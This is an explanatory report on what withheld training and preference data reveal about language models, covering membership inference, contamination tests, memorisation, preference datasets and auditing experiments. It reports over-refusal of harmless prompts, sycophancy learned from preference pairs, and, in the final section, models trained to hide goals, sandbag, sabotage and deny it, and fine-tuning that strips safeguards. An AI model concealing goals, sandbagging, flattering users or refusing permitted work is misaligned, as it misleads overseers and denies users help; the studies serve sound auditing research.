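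Even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Take an invented case in which a researcher has 1,000 candidate texts, 10 of which were in the training data. The test catches 20% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 2 members and about 10 of the other 990 texts, so roughly one flag in six is right:

2 / (2 + 9.9) ≈ 17%

If the test caught only 3.8% of members, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, about one flag in 27 would be correct. The share of correct flags also depends on what proportion of the candidates are members, which a researcher investigating a secret corpus doesn't know. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if half were members, 79% of flags would be correct even at the 3.8% rate.

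### Why a flag is not proof

The invented example also assumed that the researcher knew the false-alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can measure this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would mean training the model repeatedly without a given text and counting how often the test still flagged that text. Outsiders don't have the rest of the training data and couldn't afford to retrain the model.

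Without access to the training data, researchers usually check a test for whether a text was in it by running the test on similar texts known to be absent. Such texts are hard to find. Articles written after the cutoff date differ from the suspected texts because they mention new events. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have copied the website a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the data.

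Unpublished drafts cannot have been in the training data, but they can still be a misleading comparison for the published text. Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt from the Harry Potter books and trains a model on the rest of the web. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real book than to the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the book.

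Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had never inserted into the training data became about 4% more probable per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. Inserting a paper added only about another 2%. When they compared 13 papers they had not inserted with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the papers had been in the training data.

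With a fair comparison, however, groups of documents give much stronger evidence than single ones. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used to train OLMo 2, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model that the Allen Institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was only an earlier published checkpoint. An investigator can build a good reference model only if the developer has published the training data or something close to it, so the method works less well on models whose data is undisclosed.

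Zhang, Das and colleagues do accept some statistical proofs, if the owner of a text prepares for them. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article, then later rank all possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If the site makes an accusation only when the real number is among the top *k* of *N* possibilities, the risk of a false accusation is at most *k*/*N*, however the developer trained the model. The random number has no effect on what anyone else writes, which avoids the Harry Potter problem. But the method works only for texts marked before the developer collected them.

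### Testing for benchmark questions

Benchmarks sometimes carry a mark of this kind by accident. Their questions often come in an arbitrary order, and a model trained on the published file may learn that order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on this. The researcher calculates the probability that a model gives to the whole benchmark in its published order, then shuffles the questions many times and recalculates it for each shuffle. If the benchmark was not in the training data, every order should be about equally likely. A clearly higher probability for the published order is evidence of contamination, and the researcher can calculate the test's false-alarm rate because the shuffled versions contain exactly the same questions.

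The test could detect a benchmark of 1,000 questions that appeared only a few times in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Oren and colleagues applied it to four popular models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used the test on small chat models from Google, Meta and Mistral and reported contamination on several multilingual benchmarks, including XQUAD. The XQUAD result may not indicate contamination, because XQUAD asks several questions about each passage, and a model may assign a higher probability to an order that keeps related questions together even if it has never trained on them.

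A clean result needs even more caution, because a developer that shuffled the questions before training on them would pass, and one whose data contained reworded questions might also pass. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of testing methods, concludes that no single method detects every kind of contamination.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that "no evidence of contamination" can mean either a clean benchmark or a weak test. They give a rough formula for the smallest share of leaked questions that a test based on average scores has an 80% chance of detecting, at a 5% risk of a false alarm:

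smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

Here *m* is the number of questions tested. The strength of the test, *e*, is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean questions, divided by the standard deviation of the clean questions' scores. With 1,000 questions and a strength of 0.5, the smallest detectable share is about 16%, so a developer who had trained on a hundred of the questions might well pass. With a strength of 0.1, the smallest detectable share is 79%. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable when the number of questions it gives is small, and they advise simulating the planned test instead. They also cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues, in which only 201 of 335 audits were correct.

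Developers seldom fully report the overlap between their training data and test questions, so an audit that states how much overlap it could have missed would be an improvement. To calculate that, the auditor needs some questions known to have been in the training data and others known to have been absent, and it is again difficult to find two sets that can be compared fairly.

### What the vocabulary reveals

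Estimating the mixture of sources in the training data is easier than testing whether a particular text was included, because the evidence comes from the whole corpus. The algorithm that builds a vocabulary joins the most frequent neighbouring pair of tokens at each step, and developers often publish the joins in order.

Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the order to work out the mixture. They take samples of the likely sources, such as English text, Chinese text and Python code, and count the pairs in each. Suppose source *i* makes up an unknown share *αᵢ* of the data, and a pair has frequency *cᵢ* in that source. At each step, the pair that the algorithm joined must have been at least as common in the mixture as every pair it passed over:

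Σ *αᵢcᵢ*(joined pair) ≥ Σ *αᵢcᵢ*(any other pair)

Thousands of steps give a vast number of these inequalities, and a computer looks for the shares that come closest to satisfying them all. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's vocabulary was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the data behind GPT-3.5's was computer code.

In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) went further and estimated how common individual tokens were. They used the fact that tokens formed early are generally more frequent, in a pattern similar across languages and subjects. In the best tests on known corpora, their estimates were off by about 3%. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, which withholds its own training data.

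All these estimates describe the text used to build the vocabulary, which may differ from the text used to train the model. The model card for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss describes its training data as trillions of tokens "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". A 2025 post, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examines the model's embeddings, the rows of numbers that the weights hold for each token, for more detail. Training adjusts a token's row when the token occurs, and many training recipes gradually shrink the rows of tokens that don't occur. The non-English tokens with the largest rows included Chinese pornography and gambling phrases like those in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

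The post's author asked two versions of gpt-oss and three of GPT-5, which uses nearly the same vocabulary, to translate 50 Chinese tokens with large rows. A model receives a token as a number, without its characters, so it can't translate one that never occurred in its training. All five models translated some of the tokens at least some of the time. None could translate certain others, so those tokens were probably in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in or absent from the training data.

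The post concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. GPT-5 was probably trained on the phrases, but they may have come from elsewhere. The author found that the phrases the models recognised tended to be more common on GitHub, where some files list spam terms for moderators to block. A commenter objected that many things affect the size of a token's row, and that the analysis assumed training settings that OpenAI might not have disclosed. This objection weakens the evidence from the rows more than that from the translations.

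The more recent *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) has a better baseline for the rows. It notes that the embedding table in Alibaba's Qwen3.8 contains 243 spare rows that correspond to no token, which show what a row looks like when its token has never occurred. *WARP* (2026) uses the weights more broadly to estimate the subjects in a model's fine-tuning data and their proportions. Such estimates could expose a seriously misleading description of a model's data, but they are too coarse to show whether a filter missed a few hundred dangerous documents.

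### Memorised passages

Extraction, or getting a model to reproduce its training text, gives the strongest evidence about a particular document. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. They took 100-token passages from throughout each book, gave the model the first half of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give the 50 tokens an average probability of about 87%.

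Cooper and colleagues checked for false alarms with books published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. In one of these novels, Llama 3.1 assigned every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations a probability at least a trillion times smaller than the threshold. Because the margin is so wide, a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate is enough, which is why Zhang, Das and colleagues accept extraction as proof but reject ordinary membership inference.

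The results varied greatly between books. The table gives the share of two novels that lies in passages with a probability of at least 1%. The developers of all three models had trained them on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Given the first few words and a little help at the chapter breaks, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book. Yet it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, and most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. The amount that researchers can extract also depends on how much context they give the model. With 50 tokens, they could extract about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800 tokens nearly four-fifths.

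An exact match can prove something about the training data only if the passage is distinctive as well as long. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, still completed verses from the King James Bible quoted in one of those books, presumably because the verses appear all over the web. Such a match shows that the words were in the data, but not which copy the developer used. Other matches don't show even that the words were in the data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could complete some passages after researchers had removed them from the training data. Many of these followed an obvious pattern, such as a run of dates or the letters of the alphabet. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, found that much of what the model had memorised was software licences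 and other boilerplate.

Post-training data can leak in the same way, although it is usually a much smaller set. Developers introduce the chat format only at this stage, so text a model generates in that format tends to resemble its post-training examples. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and compared each with the published examples. Looking for nearly identical wording would have missed at least nine-tenths of the matches. One sample repeated a mathematics problem from the training set and changed only the wrong answer choices. Barbero and colleagues therefore used a program that compares meaning, and set the threshold for a match by judging examples themselves.

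They also recovered questions word for word from a model trained by reinforcement learning. This surprised them because that method rewards good answers and does not directly train the model to reproduce the questions. A fresh base model they trained on about 930,000 examples extracted from OLMo 2 did about as well as the original on most tests, but it scored 50% on following instructions, compared with 66% for the original.

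For an open-weight model with secret post-training data, such samples could give outsiders an idea of what the developer taught it, perhaps including which requests it should refuse. But outsiders could not tell which samples were real training examples and which the model had made up, because Barbero and colleagues checked this against published data, which outsiders would not have. The experiments recovered questions and example answers, but not the annotators' choices between answers.

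These methods are little use for confirming that something was left out of the training data, which is what many safety claims assert. OpenAI says that it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. If gpt-oss reproduced a long, distinctive passage from a dangerous laboratory manual, that would show the filter had missed a copy. If it reproduced nothing, the manual might still have been in the data, just as *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's. *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that statistical tests can usually show only that a developer used certain data, and proposes a way to prove that it did not. The proof relies on evidence recorded at each step of training, so the developer would have to cooperate from the start of training.

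## Human preference data and the few sets that are public

Researchers can extract some post-training examples from a finished model, but not the annotators' choices between answers. To study those choices, outsiders need the developer's records, which few developers share.

### What a record contains

A complete record has five parts: the prompt, the candidate answers, the annotator's choice, a code that identifies the annotator, and the guidelines the annotator followed. Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company collected its comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model, picked one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each, because an answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as instructions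 for making a bomb.

Annotators' choices are hard to interpret without the guidelines they were given. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), published in 2022, has two parts. For the "helpful" part, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer and took accuracy into account. For the "harmless" part, Anthropic asked them only which answer was more harmful. A false but innocuous answer could therefore lose a helpfulness comparison but win a harmlessness comparison.

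### How choices become scores

Reward models usually learn from these records through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), it predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by lowering the average of −log *P*(chosen over rejected). Meta modified this formula so that the scores had to be further apart when an annotator had rated an answer significantly better.

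The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A reward model can therefore learn that one answer is better than another without learning whether either is good.

The formula also gives each answer a single score, as if all annotators wanted the same thing. Take an invented case in which a user asks whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine. Answer A explains the risks in detail, and answer B only advises seeing a doctor. Most annotators like the detail, but a large minority are more cautious. Rearranging the formula gives the score gap that fits each group's choices, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)):

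| Annotators | Share of all annotators | How often they choose A | Score gap, *r*(A) − *r*(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who like detail | 60% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Cautious | 40% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Everyone, pooled | 100% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% | 0.49 |

The pooled gap does not describe either group's preferences. A language model trained to earn high scores will tend to give everyone answer A, which the cautious annotators would reject four times in five. A researcher could not detect this split from a file without annotator codes, because the file would look the same if every annotator chose A 62% of the time. To find the split, the researcher needs to know which choices came from the same person, or from people with similar backgrounds.

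Developers who collect several judgements of each pair of responses sometimes keep only the majority's choice, so the data may show only that A was preferred, even if 38% of the votes went to B. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that annotators often disagree because they interpret a question differently or hold different values, and that pooling their votes hides this. It cites earlier studies in which majority voting under-represented some social groups and the demographic mix of the annotators changed how the trained model behaved.

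*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests reward models that predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. A developer could take a wide spread as a sign that people disagree about an answer, though it would not show who took which side. Training such a model requires data that keeps the individual judgements. The researchers assembled four suitable public sets, the largest with about 40,000 comparisons.

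### Choices that may not be preferences

Even one person's choices can be hard to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that standard RLHF assumes annotators have a preference and that the task measures it. But sometimes the preference is weak and depends on how the question is asked, and sometimes a person with no preference picks an answer anyway.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistent people's preferences are. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers in a study of how a model should use what it remembers about a user. Three days later they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and people may waver more about this subject than they would about a dangerous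 answer. Still, the researchers thought slight preferences so unreliable that they tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better".

Meta's safety reward model predicted annotators' choices 94% of the time when they had rated an answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time, barely above chance, when they had rated it negligibly better. Annotators also agreed with each other less about close pairs. If a published dataset contained only the choices, outsiders couldn't tell firm judgements from near-guesses, so they need the strength ratings as well.

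### What developers withhold

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, more than eight times as many as HH-RLHF contains. It published the model's weights and details about the comparisons, including their number and length and how well the reward models predicted them, but not the comparisons themselves.

For the safety comparisons, Meta's annotators also recorded which answers were safe. Both were safe in 47% of the comparisons, only the preferred one was safe in 18%, and neither was safe in 35%. These add up to 100% because Meta left out every case in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Meta said it believed people would prefer the safer answer, but in the omitted cases the annotators did not. Some of those choices may have been careless clicks, and others may have been complaints about a needless refusal. Without the data, outsiders cannot tell how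 many such cases there were or why annotators chose as they did.

Who the annotators are also matters. While collecting example answers for instruction tuning, Meta noticed that using different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. Futurism describes data labellers as a vast remote workforce, often in poorer countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, and typically overworked and underpaid. But the work has also attracted people with specialised training. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) reported that the gig-work platform Outlier was recruiting journalists. A Kenyan crowdworker and an American journalist might well disagree about which answer to a political question is better.

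Three of the 100 questions that the Foundation Model Transparency Index asks companies are about new data made by people: the main sources, the instructions given to the workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. These three are among twelve questions about how companies acquire data, and Wan and colleagues report an average score of 31% on the twelve. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on all twelve, so none of them adequately answered any of the three. OpenAI scored one point out of twelve, and IBM scored all twelve. In the previous edition, several companies improved their scores on such questions by stating that they used no human labour. None of the 100 questions covers how often annotators agreed.

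### What leaked in 2025

In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators, had kept client projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reporters reviewed 85 documents totaling thousands of pages. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google that described weaknesses in its chatbot Bard and how contractors should address them.

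The magazine Inc. uncovered safety guidelines from another supplier, Surge AI, on subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. Business Insider also found a Surge AI spreadsheet of websites that workers should use or avoid while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The spreadsheet listed Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine* as approved and *The New York Times* and Reddit as barred, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. It stayed public until Business Insider raised the matter, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*.

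Anthropic said that Surge AI had made the list without Anthropic's knowledge or involvement. If so, the list would have been missing even if Anthropic had published all its own guidelines. Someone checking how annotators worked would need the supplier's documents as well as the developer's.

The most serious leak was Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. Reuters reported that the rules had allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children and give false medical information. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed some of the worst sections, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety*.

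A researcher with only the weights might have got such an answer from the model, but could not have told whether the training had failed and needed improving, or had worked as intended and the rules themselves needed improving. The programmer Willison (2025) understood why Meta kept the document confidential but found this frustrating, because such documents are among the best accounts of how these systems should behave.

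### The public sets

A few organisations have published preference data, and the main sets differ a great deal in who did the judging:

| Set | Approximate size | Who judged | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 166,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | No definition of harm; no annotator codes |
| OpenAssistant | 161,000 messages, with ratings and rankings | More than 13,000 volunteers | Volunteers chose themselves |
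| PRISM | 8,000 conversations | 1,500 paid participants in 75 countries | Too small to represent most countries |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA) | 40,000 comparisons | Hired annotators, several per comparison | Shows that people disagree, but not which groups |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 167,000 preferences | People and models | Answers only from models in or descended from the Llama family |
| Dolci pairs for Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | 260,000 pairs | Other models, or no judge at all | Models' own preferences undocumented |

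OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that recruited people online to write and rank chatbot conversations in 35 languages. Its organisers surveyed a small number of contributors and found that most were young men, so the data may be a poor guide to other people's preferences.

PRISM comes closest to what the medicine example requires. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Hale and colleagues, 2024) links each participant's ratings to a survey of that person's background and views, so a researcher can look for a split like the one between annotators who prefer detail and those who prefer caution. But the 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, which is far too few to say what Kenyans or Chileans want from a chatbot.

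NVIDIA's datasets record several people's judgements of the same pair of answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extends this to a wide range of tasks and languages. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) sorts answers into 19 categories of harm and grades their severity. It also includes separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, so users can see when the two conflict.

### An audit of HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is the best-known of these sets. Developers had used it to train more than 200 models by the time Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues examined it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). They believed theirs was the first outside audit of any preference dataset.

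Anthropic built the harmless part of the data by asking crowdworkers to provoke the model into harmful answers. It did not define harm because it hoped for more varied conversations. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while others asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. The data do not record how serious each case was, so both kinds of question count equally.

The auditors read a random 4,200 of the 42,000 answers that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful, and sorted them into three groups:

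| Type of chosen answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refused, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answered the dangerous request or insulted a minority | 43.7% |

Crowdworkers had picked most of the harmful answers because the alternative was worse. A reward model can still learn from these choices that one bad answer is less bad than another, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores. The harmful answers do much more damage if a developer trains a model to imitate the chosen answers, as people using a file labelled "chosen" and "rejected" may well do. The auditors labelled each conversation only once, so another reader might have sorted some differently.

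They then trained three older models on the data. They chose old models because these had not already had extensive safety training. Each went through instruction tuning on the chosen answers, followed by direct preference optimization. The auditors compared three versions of the data: the helpful part alone, the full set, and the full set without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of safe requests the model refused, and the second is the share of unsafe requests:

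| Model | Helpful part only | Full set | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 34% / 61% | 23% / 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16% / 44% | 17% / 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26% / 63% | 21% / 59% |

The full set made all three models refuse dangerous requests much more often, but it also made them refuse many harmless ones. Some of these refusals expressed confusion rather than an objection to the request. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs, in phrases such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". These phrases resemble the failed answers that crowdworkers had preferred to toxic ones.

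The models refused safe prompts more often when they mentioned certain groups. The auditors wrote 2,500 prompts by inserting each of the 50 identity terms into the same 50 questions about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full set refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the data, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part. The models had apparently learned to associate some groups' names with danger.

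Removing the identity terms reduced needless refusals in two of the three models, which supports this explanation. It also reduced refusals of dangerous requests in all three, so some of the effect probably came from removing safety examples. Because the models were first trained to imitate the chosen answers, the experiment cannot show how much of the harm would remain under RLHF with a reward model.

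The audit is also relevant to Llama 2, because Meta trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmless comparisons as well as on Meta's own comparisons, which outsiders cannot audit. Neither answer was safe in 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, which is similar to the auditors' figure of 43.7% for harmful choices, although Meta at least labelled those cases. In a separate study, Chehbouni and others had found that Llama 2's trade-off between safety and helpfulness was worse for some demographic groups. Anthropic's data may have contributed to this, but outsiders cannot separate its influence from that of Meta's comparisons.

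### Judgements made by other models

Human judgements are slow to collect, so developers increasingly use models' judgements instead, as the makers of Apertus 1.5 did. Human annotators also sometimes use models without permission, so a dataset labelled as human may be partly synthetic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI contractors were reportedly fired for using AI to train ChatGPT* describes one reported case.

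*TaP* (2025) compared human and model judgements on 300 random samples and concluded that the models reliably reflect human preferences. People agreed with each other on nearly 80% of the samples. But high average agreement can hide a minority's views. In the medicine example, a model that always chose answer A would match 62% of human choices but almost none of the cautious annotators' choices. A random set of 300 samples would also probably contain few of the dangerous requests that safety training is meant to handle.

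Meta's tests were less encouraging, with GPT-4 matching the choices of Meta's annotators only about 58% of the time. Meta's own reward models matched them only 63% to 65% of the time on the kind of comparison each was built for, so much of the shortfall probably came from pairs that people found hard to tell apart. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

Olmo 3's Dolci data show how far developers have moved from asking people which answers they prefer. Ettinger and colleagues had good example answers, but training their model to imitate them no longer improved it. So they paired these answers with much worse ones and trained the model on the contrast. This method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the difference between two answers matters more than the quality of either.

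*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the makeup of one set of these pairs. In 125,000 of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The method assumes the larger model's answer is better, so nobody compared the two. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

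Anyone can read all 260,000 pairs, but not the judgements that shaped Qwen3-32B and the GPT judge, so Olmo 3 can inherit preferences that the Allen Institute never chose. The 2026 study found one likely example. Sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after training on these pairs, and further reinforcement learning did not remove it. The model became more sycophantic when the researchers trained it on the delta-learning pairs alone than when they trained it on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

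They could make that comparison because the Allen Institute had published the data and the checkpoint from before this stage. But they found that the tendency could spread through neutral data, so someone who only read the pairs looking for flattery might have missed it.

### What reward models learn from elsewhere

Some of a reward model's faults come from the comparisons it is trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models acting as judges, and found that they preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. On vague and jargon-filled answers, they went against human preferences more than half the time. The researchers looked for the cause in widely used public training data, where a feature such as structure can be more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. Training on new comparisons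 that they wrote to counteract the biases reduced the average mismatch with human preferences by only 6.9%.

A reward model's values also depend on the language model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) first found consistent differences in values between leading reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. Different preference data might have caused these differences, so the researchers trained their own reward models from both Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. The differences remained and were durable. The researchers also varied the amount of preference data to test how far additional data could reduce them.

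Even if a developer released every comparison, guideline and annotator code, outsiders could not explain all of the reward model's values without access to its pretraining data, which is secret for Llama and Gemma.

### Reasons for keeping the data private

Privacy is a good reason for withholding some preference data. Contractors who review conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that users often shared their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. A company should not publish such conversations without the users' consent. But this concern hardly applies to Llama 2's comparisons, because the annotators wrote the prompts themselves. A developer could protect the annotators' own privacy by replacing their names with random codes, which would still show which judgements came from the same person. PRISM also published background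 information about its participants, but a developer doing the same would need to make sure that nobody could identify a participant from an unusual combination of details.

Universities rarely collect a million comparisons because of the cost. A company that has already paid for them could publish them at little extra cost, but keeps them private because competitors would benefit from its spending. Meta had evidence that they would. Its reward models were still improving as it added data, and it expected better reward models to lead directly to better chatbots. Meta had itself benefited from others' data, since it began training its reward models on comparisons that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had published.

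However, preference data loses commercial value quickly. Meta gathered new comparisons every week because its reward models became less accurate as the chatbot's answers changed. Comparisons between early versions of Llama 2 can be worth little to a company building a model in 2026, but they could still help a researcher learn why Llama 2 refused harmless requests. A developer could protect most of its advantage by waiting a year or two to publish the data.

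Withholding guidelines is harder to justify. They contain no user conversations and publishing them costs almost nothing, though it may give competitors some ideas. Publication can also embarrass a company, as it did Meta, but the embarrassment led Meta to remove rules it should never have had.

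## Experiments on whether withheld data matter for safety

Leaks like the one of Meta's guidelines are too rare to show how often withheld material would change a judgement about a model's safety. So researchers have trained models with known faults and asked auditors to find the faults, or changed one part of the training data and measured the effect.

### Looking for a hidden goal

The best-known of these experiments is an auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then asked teams of researchers with different levels of access to identify the goal.

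A game like this can show that auditors with certain materials are able to find a certain fault, but it is much worse at measuring how much each material helped. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gives three reasons: people who have learned the answer cannot play again, auditors vary in skill, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. If a team with the training data finds the fault and a team without the data does not, the first team may just have been more skilled.

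Anthropic replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start the same game afresh as often as needed. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they found it 42% of the time. Two kinds of tool were key to finding the goal: a search of the training data by meaning, and interpretability tools, which examine the numbers a model computes internally. The success rates may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test. Agents also lose track of long investigations in ways that people do not, so a tool may help a human team more or less than it helps an agent.

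The UK AI Security Institute has since run a game with human teams on sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and gave the harmless ones odd habits as decoys. The auditors did not know how the other team had trained any of them. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. Taylor and colleagues say that a single team and ten models, counting a practice round, cannot support any statistical guarantee.

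Anthropic had a better result in January 2026 with five altered versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher who did not know which was which reviewed an automated auditor's findings and classified all five correctly within two hours. The chance of doing so by guessing is about one in 32. On its own, the automated auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs, because its overall report missed incriminating conversations among some 2,100 transcripts. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result is weak evidence about models that conceal their faults.

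A much larger study, *AuditBench*, followed in February. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the investigated model to continue. The scoring was generous, because the agent could name ten possible behaviours and needed only one to be right.

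None of the tool sets included the training data, so the study cannot show what the data would have added. It does show that an audit's value depends on how the developer trained the model. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and the gain largely disappeared after the stronger of two methods of training models not to confess. An outsider who finds nothing wrong with a model therefore needs to know something about its training to judge how reassuring that is.

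### Audits with and without the training data

One experiment varied access to the data while keeping the auditor the same. Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can remove a model's safeguards this way with examples that each look innocent. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight harmful training sets of this kind and five harmless ones, and fine-tuned OpenAI models on them. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could compare each model with the original and gave a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in all.

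| What the auditor could do | Harmful models caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read examples and question the models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, and adapt the standard test to what it had read | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with a summary of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

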